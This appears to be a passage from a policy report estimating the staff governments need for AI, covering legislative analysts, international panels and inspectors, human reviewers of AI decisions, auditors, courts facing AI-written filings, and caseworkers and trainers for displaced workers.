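No single body replaced the OTA. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies write studies on request. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, began a small programme of technology assessments in 2002. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of about 70 staff, which later grew to more than 100. Congress has therefore regained a good part of the headcount it lost, but the GAO team also audits science programmes, while the OTA's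 140 people worked only on assessments.

### A thousand bills and few people to read them

Most American AI laws now come from the states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Organisations that track legislation counted more than 1,000 in 2025. Members of Congress introduced well over 100 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but Congress passed almost none of them.

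Suppose a proper analysis of one bill takes 40 hours, and an analyst has 900 hours a year for such work, as in the estimate for the EU's AI Office. Analyzing a thousand bills would then take 40,000 hours, or about 44 full-time analysts for the whole country. The average state has 20 bills and would need less than one full-time analyst.

State legislatures employ some 30,000 people in total, but many legislatures meet for only about three months a year. An analyst has 225 hours in that time, so 20 bills would require three or four people who understand AI and are free in the same few weeks. Few states can justify employing them for the rest of the year. Sharing analysts between states would be cheaper, particularly since many of the bills are similar.

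In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The report has 23 named contributors, mostly from universities. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished in June. They took no position on any bill, but recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, testing by third parties and a system for reporting harmful incidents. That September, Newsom signed a law with several of these features.

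This was much quicker than most OTA studies, and it clearly influenced the law. But it depended on a governor's request and on academics who had the time. California also has some of the world's best AI departments a short drive from its capital, an advantage that states such as Nebraska lack. The group left out AI's effects on jobs because the request did not cover them.

### Who staffs the international talks

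International bodies rely even more on outside experts. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over the objection of the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on AI and summarise it each year without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to support them from existing resources, so the panel did not get a large new staff.

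More than 100 experts contribute to a separate project, the International AI Safety Report. AISI provides its secretariat, so some of the British institute's non-technical staff also serve other countries. Someone has to manage the authors, collect comments from about 30 governments and decide what to do when governments disagree about the wording.

Governments have to negotiate what to do about the problems that panels describe. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States and China did not sign. Even these modest promises create work, because an alert is useful only if someone in each country receives it, understands it and can reach the right minister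 that day.

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI. A body that checked compliance itself would need a much larger permanent staff than an expert panel does. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It employs about 2,500 people, including about 300 inspectors. Together, the inspectors spend around 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 47 days each. They spend the rest of their time on preparation, analysis, reports and training.

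These figures allow a rough estimate of the staff needed to inspect AI. Suppose the new body had to check 100 large data centres four times a year, with three inspectors spending five days at each visit. That would take 6,000 days in the field a year. At the IAEA's 47 days per inspector, the body would need about 130 inspectors, plus lawyers, analysts, translators and managers. This is a small organisation by international standards. But the IAEA measures a physical material that is hard to hide and easy to identify, while data centre inspectors would have to work out what the chips had been calculating. Many of the IAEA's 2,500 staff work in other areas, such as medicine and farming, so its total is not a good guide to the size of an AI inspectorate.

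The hardest question is whether the United States and China would let inspectors in, and hiring staff would not settle it. The IAEA's inspectors have access because states accepted treaties that grant it. If a few large countries refuse, a monitoring body could still collect public information and incident reports, and a few dozen analysts might be enough for that.

Small and poor countries have trouble taking part in international AI negotiations. A UN advisory group found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, while seven countries had joined all of them. Part of the reason is that some of these initiatives were open only to members of a particular group of countries, but a shortage of staff also contributes. A small state may have five diplomats in New York to cover everything from fishing to peacekeeping.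 If three AI meetings take place in the same week, all five may be too busy to attend or to read the drafts beforehand.

Countries that lack their own AI evaluators could benefit from working together, as small island states have done in climate negotiations since 1990. Those states formed an alliance to share positions, and they rely on outside lawyers for advice. Burnham has offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries, and such help can lead to local capacity. Leung visited Australia's government in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. For a country that cannot afford its own centre, British advice is far better than none, but the country would still depend on British experts to explain the risks when it negotiates with Britain.

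## Reviewing AI decisions: human oversight, auditing and the courts

When an organisation lets AI make or draft decisions, somebody still has to check the results, answer for them and deal with people who object. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from British local government. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary came out as "something completely different". She caught the mistake because she read the summary, and an interviewee said the person being assessed might otherwise not have got the right care plan.

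It is often unclear who should check AI decisions. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in councils and in services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing an AI tool lacks the authority or skill to do so. Some council staff also use ChatGPT secretly, and a manager is unlikely to look for AI errors in what appears to be a colleague's own work.

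### Why checking becomes scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will come to limit the whole economy. Their model compares two costs. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones:

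| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, whose output users can judge in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take more checking. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the harm from any errors, so competition pushes companies to use AI without checking its work enough.

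The supply of people who can check AI decisions may also shrink. An accountant learns to spot a bad set of accounts by preparing many ordinary ones, and AI now does much of that junior work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but not yet of a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice with AI could replace some of the lost experience.

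The argument made by Catalini and colleagues is weaker where a machine can do the checking. A computer can test a program or verify a formal proof without much human time, but it cannot so easily establish whether a claimant is too ill to work. They also warn against using one AI to check another, since both may have the same blind spots. The economist Pascual Restrepo, whose work they discuss, expects growth to depend on computing power and no longer require human work once AI can do every essential task. The two accounts differ mainly on whether AI will take over verification.

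### How many reviewers a benefits agency needs

The staffing formula used for the AI Office works here too, once it includes the share of decisions that people review:

**reviewers needed = (decisions per year × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ working minutes per reviewer per year**

Suppose a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year with AI, and each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year and spends 80% of that time, or 72,000 minutes, on reviews. For the share of decisions that people review, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from a method called READY. Two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

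| Minutes per review | Reviewers at 29.6% | Reviewers at 39.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 27 |
| 15 | 62 | 82 |
| 30 | 123 | 163 |

If each review takes 15 minutes, choosing the wrong one of two almost equally accurate systems would cost the agency 20 extra salaries. These figures are probably too low for real benefit claims, because the READY comparison aimed for 76% reliability, and an agency that got about a quarter of its decisions wrong would be in serious trouble.

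Appeals need staff too. If 2% of claimants appeal and each appeal takes three hours, the agency needs another 50 people. This limits how much it can save by reviewing fewer decisions. At 15 minutes per review, halving the 29.6% review rate would save about 31 reviewers, but roughly 12,000 extra appeals, or 1.2% of all decisions, would cancel the saving.

### When an agency cannot afford reviewers

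Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, thinks his department has already passed this point. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas told a conference in October 2026 that government lacks the resources to keep a person in the loop. He would give AI agents minimal privileges, let them do the work and report back, and have the department monitor its networks continuously. Rojas was talking about IT tools, so his remarks don't mean that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food aid.

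Officials from other agencies at the same event described various ways of managing AI:

- An adviser at Customs and Border Protection still wants a person in the loop.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.
- The National Institutes of Health is building a system for applying its data, spending and other policies to the AI it deploys.
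- The Library of Congress has a dedicated operations role to support staff who experiment with AI.
- The State Department teaches new diplomats how they should and should not use it.

The State Department also estimates that its chatbot saves each staff member about two hours a week. That is enough time for eight 15-minute reviews if managers set it aside for checking.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. Rojas proposes moving from the first to the second. This would require far fewer people, but a monitor who sees only unusual activity will miss a wrong decision that looks normal.

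### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight, the power to change or stop what an AI system does, for every high-risk system. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much
- interpret the output correctly
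- ignore or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Older EU data protection law also limits significant decisions made entirely by machine and often gives people a right to human intervention.

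The Act sets no general minimum for the share of decisions people must review or for the time they must spend on review. The agency in the example could employ 62 reviewers or six and argue either way that its oversight was effective. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so regulators have not had to settle such arguments.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 article by Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the job the policies give them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show before using it that the proposed oversight works. In a 2019 experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make people's judgements about defendants awaiting trial more accurate,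 and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

In a much larger experiment since then, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, others from one that was not. According to the European Commission (2025), which ran the study, participants were just as likely to follow either system. The result suggests that loan officers are not a reliable check against discrimination, which may be hard to see in a single file.

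Most of the other good experiments involve doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an early one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

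Newer studies use chatbots. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The sources made the AI's mistakes more dangerous. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The samples are small, but the difference is very large. Agencies often ask for AI that cites its evidence so that staff can check it, but the citations could make staff less likely to object.

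Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Physicians who received unaltered advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on six cases, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

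Two pathology studies seem much more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations.

These low rates are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. By the same measure, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer in only 3% of decisions. But when they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer about 35% of the time. The 3% figure is a better guide to how much a good AI harms its users, but the 35% figure matters more for deciding whether human review is a safeguard.

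A reviewer also has to improve on what the AI would do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If that holds elsewhere, the main reason to have a reviewer is less to raise average accuracy than to handle unusual cases and answer for the decision. But reviewers seem least reliable on difficult cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

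These experiments don't show how a benefits caseworker behaves when tired and facing a backlog. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial tasks. Experimenters also plant many errors to have enough to measure. If errors are rarer in real work, reviewers may become less alert, but they may also know their own files better than a doctor in an experiment knows an invented patient.

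The results can still give a rough idea of what review achieves. Suppose 5% of the benefits agency's million decisions are wrong, and it picks 29.6% of decisions at random for review. Reviewers see 14,800 of the 50,000 errors. If they resist the AI as often as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did, about 65% of the time, they correct about 9,600 errors and leave more than 40,000. Doubling the number of reviewers would correct another 9,600. Sending the existing reviewers the most doubtful decisions might achieve the same gain without new staff. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) likewise stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

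### Auditors and corporate AI governance staff

An auditor examines the whole system instead of individual decisions, and can find patterns that are not visible in any single case. If a lender's AI rejects women slightly too often, a reviewer with one application will probably see nothing wrong, but an auditor with 50,000 applications can measure the disparity in rejection rates.

The best-known count of this workforce comes from Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance, meaning services and tools for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, and that they employed about 12,600 people. That is nearly 50 times the staff of the government's own AI Security Institute, though the comparison is loose because only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance and the estimate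 includes people who build software tools as well as auditors.

Companies also employ AI governance staff, who keep lists of the AI systems in use, assess risks before a launch and write the rules for employees. Many come from privacy or compliance jobs. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people for its 2025 report on the profession, and 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance. Only 1.5% expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the following year. The IAPP's contacts are more likely than most people to work somewhere that takes AI governance seriously, and the association sells training and a certificate in the field. The survey is therefore good evidence of demand among such employers but weak evidence of demand at the average company.

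People can call themselves AI auditors without a general licence. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify compliance. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

A company usually pays for its own AI audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had the same problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created a public board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no equivalent board or restrictions.

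Since 2023, New York City employers have had to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell, because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether it applies to them. More auditors would not have helped, because few employers were asking for audits.

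### AI-written filings in the courts

Courts have to read whatever people file, and AI has made filing much easier. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) warned that cheap legal drafting could help people reach the courts but leave the courts less able to deliver justice. Two large studies of American federal courts have measured how much filings have risen.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 financial year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in simpler fields, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely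 visible in patents.

Cases with a self-represented party also became busier. In their first 180 days, the average number of docket entries, which record events such as motions, replies, orders and hearings, rose from 16.9 to 23.3 per case. Because there were also more cases, the total number of these entries per court rose to 158% above its earlier average. In cases with lawyers on both sides, entries per case rose by 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

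Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in people suing without a lawyer, and also scored their complaints for signs of AI, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. He estimated that 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard court form had AI-like writing, after allowing for those that would have scored highly even before ChatGPT.

These complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. A clerk reviewing a 5,000-word complaint would therefore have about eight more citations to check. But courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Shah and Levy, however, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Both findings can be right, because if 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by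 only about one point.

Researchers disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes it to rising household debt and the Trump administration's cuts to the agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers. It also questions the reliability of the AI detector that Shah and Levy used. The cuts may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already climbed from 11.4% to 14.5% in the 2024 financial year, before Trump returned to office. Debt is harder to rule out. False alarms are unlikely to explain the detector's results, since it flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 but 18% of those from early 2026. AI was probably a large cause, though neither study can prove it.

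Georgetown Law is more persuasive when it objects to calling these people a burden. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, so some of the extra work comes from people getting something they would otherwise have gone without.

Neither study measured staff time, but the docket entries allow a rough estimate. Multiplying cases by entries per case gives about 390,000 entries a year before AI and 970,000 in 2025. If each extra entry takes someone at the court 15 minutes, the increase comes to about 145,000 hours, or 120 full-time staff at 1,200 hours each. Spread over 94 district courts, that is little more than one person per court. The courts could manage this increase if clerks could do all of the work, but some of it needs a judge, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

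The pressure may be greater outside the federal courts. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts, which hear more than 90% of American civil cases under simpler rules and often for lower fees. Tribunals, ombudsmen and complaints departments are easier still to approach. Because writing to them was never very hard, AI might increase the length of complaints more than their number. The benefits agency should not assume a surge in appeals, because the self-represented share of federal Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared. It could check cheaply by recording how many appeals arrive each month and how long staff spend on each.

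## Helping workers and schools adapt: caseworkers, trainers and teachers

If AI puts people out of work, most of the staff who help them will work in benefit offices, job centres and colleges. Rich countries have run these services through earlier waves of layoffs, so the evidence on what their staff achieve is better than the evidence on AI regulators or policy advisers.

### How much displacement there is so far

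AI has not yet caused an obvious rise in unemployment, but *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that it may be slowing hiring in the United States. People affected by slower hiring are harder to find. Someone who loses a job can usually claim unemployment benefit and so meets a caseworker, but a graduate who never gets a first job often cannot claim it.

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement, because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. Still, a fall of about 2% a year is small for an industry with high staff turnover, and employers could manage much of it without layoffs.

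In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion.

These figures can all be right, because the Philippine total includes back-office and computing work as well as call centres, and companies may be moving jobs there from more expensive countries while the worldwide total shrinks. Even in the Philippines, the problem is a lack of entry-level openings. None of this yet requires many more caseworkers, but it suggests that services for first-time job seekers may need attention sooner than services for people who have lost their jobs.

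### From benefit claim to new job

Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* follows a fictional worker, Tony, who loses his job at an Ohio car parts factory when his employer installs robots. A clerk laid off because of AI would go through much the same steps.

| Step | Who does the work | Where people wait |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim | Claims staff at a state agency, and adjudicators for disputed claims | Too few experienced adjudicators |
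| Assessment | Job centre staff, who check eligibility and test reading, maths and aptitude | Job centres close or cut their hours |
| Advice | A career counsellor | Budget cuts reduce the number of counsellors |
| Training | Teachers at colleges, vocational institutes and employers | Courses fill up or public funding runs out |
| Placement | Counsellors, and staff who collect vacancies from employers | Too few suitable jobs |

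The process is slow. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a large American trial in which people who took courses typically began about three months after joining the study and finished five months later. Many local areas ran out of training money during the trial. A shortage at one step can waste staff time at another, for example when a counsellor spends an hour choosing a course that nobody can pay for.

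Counsellors also have many courses to choose from. Jacobs reports that the main federal programme funds about 7,000 training providers offering some 75,000 courses, and that the websites describing them give little comparable information on results.

### The backlog of 2020

The worst recent failure came at the first step. Americans made 29.4 million initial benefit claims in March and April 2020, when the pandemic shut businesses. The Century Foundation, a think tank, calculated that states had paid only 47% of them.

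The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024) audits how six states handled unemployment claims during the pandemic. Their claims rose from about 1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 5.3 million in the second. The usual federal standard is for states to make 87% of first payments within 21 days. Between April 2020 and September 2021, the six states made 70% of first payments within that time, and 51% in the worst quarter.

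The states hired more people, raising average staffing from 873 positions per state to 2,060 in about three months, an increase of 136%, but five of the six states still considered it insufficient. New recruits could not immediately replace people who knew the rules. Arizona had said in its plan for the 2020 financial year that it had 34 adjudicators and needed 54, and it blamed late payments on the loss of experienced staff. Officials in six states also told GAO, the federal spending auditor, that they were short of experienced staff and had trouble with their computer systems.

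Georgia cut its unemployment insurance staff by 32% between 2013 and 2019. According to Axios' *Georgia left thousands waiting for COVID unemployment aid* (2022), more than 37,000 people in the state waited over 120 days for their first payment. The state's labour commissioner blamed the wave of calls, ineligible applicants, missed deadlines and fraud, but state auditors also pointed to the lack of staff.

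Some states moved staff from checking payments for errors to processing claims. That helped with the backlog, but it left the federal government less able to measure fraud and overpayment.

Layoffs due to AI would probably build up more slowly than those caused by a lockdown, which would leave agencies more time to train new staff. However, an agency that cuts its staff whenever unemployment is low will have few experienced people to train the recruits it needs later.

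### What caseworkers achieve

Some of the best evidence on caseloads, the number of people each caseworker handles at a time, comes from Germany. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?*, studied a pilot in which the federal employment agency added 490 caseworkers to 14 of its 779 local offices. By May 2007, each caseworker in those offices had about 40 people on unemployment insurance, compared with about 100 elsewhere.

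| Measure | Pilot offices before | Estimated effect over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Local unemployment rate | 3.0% | Down 0.39 percentage points |
| Average time unemployed | 160 days | Down 6 days |
| Share of clients who found regular jobs | 31.7% | Up 1.9 percentage points |

The agency did not choose the offices at random, so Hainmueller and colleagues matched them with similar offices and found that both groups had followed the same trend before the pilot. This makes the result fairly convincing, though the estimate for time unemployed was less stable when they changed the matching method.

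More staff may not explain the whole improvement. The agency also gave the pilot offices new performance targets and told them to assign at least 30% of caseworkers to finding vacancies, compared with about 20% elsewhere. Offices also raised the rate at which they penalised clients by 63%, for example for not looking hard enough for work. Some people may have found jobs more because of this pressure than because of better advice.

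The extra caseworkers cost €34.5 million in the first year, or about €70,000 each. In an earlier version of the study, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) estimated that lower benefit spending covered this cost after about ten months. But Germany was in a boom and employers were hiring. The same caseworkers would probably have saved less in a town where AI had just removed the main source of office jobs.

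Austria later ran a randomised trial, reported in *The Impact of Lower Caseloads in Public Employment Services on the Unemployed*. Lower caseloads again led to more meetings, job offers and penalties, and shortened unemployment. But some people left unemployment by giving up on work, and women and foreigners spent more time out of the labour force. Wages in the new jobs did not improve. A government that judges its caseworkers only by the number of people claiming benefits would count someone who gives up as a success.

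A much smaller amount of help had a surprisingly large effect in the United States. Between 2011 and 2013, Mathematica and its partners randomly divided more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centres into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as a room with computers and job listings. The second could also get help from staff, and the third could get publicly funded training as well.

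Over 30 months, people in the group with staff help received an average of just 27 more minutes of one-to-one time than people with only basic services. They also got help through more workshops and assessments. In surveys, they reported earning about $7,100 (20%) more over that period, while employment records showed a gain of $3,300 (7%) over three years. The records leave out self-employment and informal work, but they cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory, so the lower figure is safer.

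### Does retraining work?

The same trial is much less informative about training. Half of the people who could get publicly funded training took a course, but so did 41% of those who could get only staff help, who paid with other funds or their own money. With such a small difference in training between the two groups, Mathematica found no significant gain in earnings and called the evidence inconclusive.

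Jacobs, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, treats this as evidence that the training failed. That goes too far, but his wider review gives good reasons to doubt public retraining. About 500,000 people a year use the two main federal programmes for adults and displaced workers, and about 200,000 of them receive training vouchers. He cites research suggesting that around 40% of trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs. Nursing assistant, one of the most common, pays less than $25,000 a year. Parents may also be unable to afford childcare during a course, and older workers may see little point in starting a new career just before retirement. Jacobs concludes that governments should not assume public retraining will be a useful response to AI.

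The studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs because of foreign trade, disagree more sharply. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. Participants earned less at first, largely because they were in class instead of at work. They had almost caught up by the fourth year, but their total income over the four years was still lower. By one estimate, to come out ahead they would have needed to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from then until retirement.

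The economist Benjamin Hyman found a far more positive result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, using data on 300,000 workers. Some Labor Department officials were more lenient than others in deciding which groups of laid-off workers qualified for help. Because chance largely determined who got a lenient official, Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not receive help. Those who did earned $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

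Hyman's study is the stronger of the two because it covers a longer period and is less likely to confuse the effects of training with differences between the people who choose it. D'Amico and Schochet themselves warned that four years might be too short, and that many trainees had finished their courses during a severe recession. But Hyman's method mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, where officials might disagree, and other workers could benefit more or less.

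Even a good programme can fail by reaching too few people. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) notes that competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the US trade adjustment programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. In the programme's first six years, during the 1960s, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

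Unstable funding also made it hard to keep staff. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative money every year, so they could not easily hire permanent counsellors.

Staff running a similar programme for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. That could be even harder than tracing a layoff to imports, since an employer may adopt AI, lose a customer and reorganise a department in the same year. Leibenluft thinks most help should go to displaced workers whatever caused their layoffs. This would also save staff time, because they wouldn't have to investigate each layoff.

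### How many caseworkers a country would need

Suppose AI displaces a million workers in Germany, about 2% of everyone in work, over ten years in the slow case or two years in the fast case. If each person needs a caseworker for six months, the number who need one at any time is half the yearly number of layoffs.

| | 100,000 layoffs a year | 500,000 layoffs a year |
|---|---|---|
| People who need a caseworker at any time | 50,000 | 250,000 |
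| Caseworkers at 100 people each | 500 | 2,500 |
| Caseworkers at 40 people each | 1,250 | 6,250 |

Germany's employment agency had about 10,800 caseworkers in December 2006. That figure is 20 years old, but it comes from the same offices as the caseload evidence. If each caseworker handled 40 people, the agency would need about 12% more caseworkers in the slow case and 58% more in the fast case. If jobs became so scarce that people needed help for a year instead of six months, the agency would need 12,500 extra caseworkers in the fast case, more than it had in total in 2006.

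It would also be hard to give people displaced by AI a caseworker with 40 clients while everyone else had one with 140, the average in 2006. Reducing the caseload to 40 for all 1.5 million clients at the time would have taken about 27,000 more caseworkers, far more than the AI layoffs would require, even in the fast case.

Recruitment at this scale might be possible. The German pilot hired and trained its 490 caseworkers in about three months. Most came from private companies and universities, and each received four to 12 weeks of training. The fast case requires nearly 13 times as many caseworkers.

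The American trial suggests an option that needs fewer staff. Giving 500,000 people an extra 27 minutes each takes 225,000 hours, or 250 counsellors each working 900 hours a year, in addition to the staff who run the basic service. Nobody has shown that such brief help would be enough after mass layoffs. Still, a government that cannot find 6,250 caseworkers should probably offer everyone a short meeting before it offers a few people intensive support.

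Training needs its own staff. If a third of the displaced workers took five-month courses in classes of 20, the courses would need about 3,500 trainers at any one time in the fast case and about 700 in the slow case.

### Wage insurance and cash

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, paying up to half the lost wages for two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year and reach the limit at the end of the second year.

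*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the qualifying age for wage insurance. The researchers' summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), reports that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Eligible workers also earned over $18,000 more across four years, not counting the insurance payments. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the programme's cost.

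Wage insurance should also need fewer staff, since it does not require training. An official has to confirm the old wage, the new wage and the person's eligibility. A German caseworker with 40 clients at a time, each staying six months, would see 80 a year and have about 19 working hours for each. If a wage insurance claim took three hours, 1,000 staff could handle 500,000 claims a year.

Wage insurance helps only people who can find another job, which is its main limitation. A large scheme might also let employers offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. The evidence comes from workers close to 50, so a 25-year-old might respond differently.

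Cash support does not depend on finding a job, but the number of staff it needs varies with its rules. Unemployment insurance had long queues in 2020 because officials had to check each claimant's work history and reason for leaving their job. By early June that year, the US tax authority had sent out about 160 million payments of up to $1,200 per adult. It already had most people's details and had to make very few individual decisions. A government that wants to help people quickly after sudden layoffs could therefore start with a simple payment and use its caseworkers for those who still have no job a few months later. This would cost more, since some of the money would go to people who did not need it.

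### Teachers and colleges

Schools prepare people who have not yet started work, including the graduates affected by slower hiring. AI also changes teachers' own work. Because chatbots can write essays, homework no longer reliably shows what a pupil can do, so teachers have to set more work in class or question pupils about what they wrote. Many schools also want them to teach pupils when to use AI and how to check its answers. Teachers in vocational colleges have to revise whole courses as employers change what they want from new staff.

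The United States has about 3.2 million public school teachers. If each took a 20-hour course on AI in a group of 25, the courses would require about 2,800 trainers for a year. The teachers themselves would spend 64 million hours on the course, equal to about 43,000 people working full time for a year, and schools would have to pay for those hours or take them from other work.

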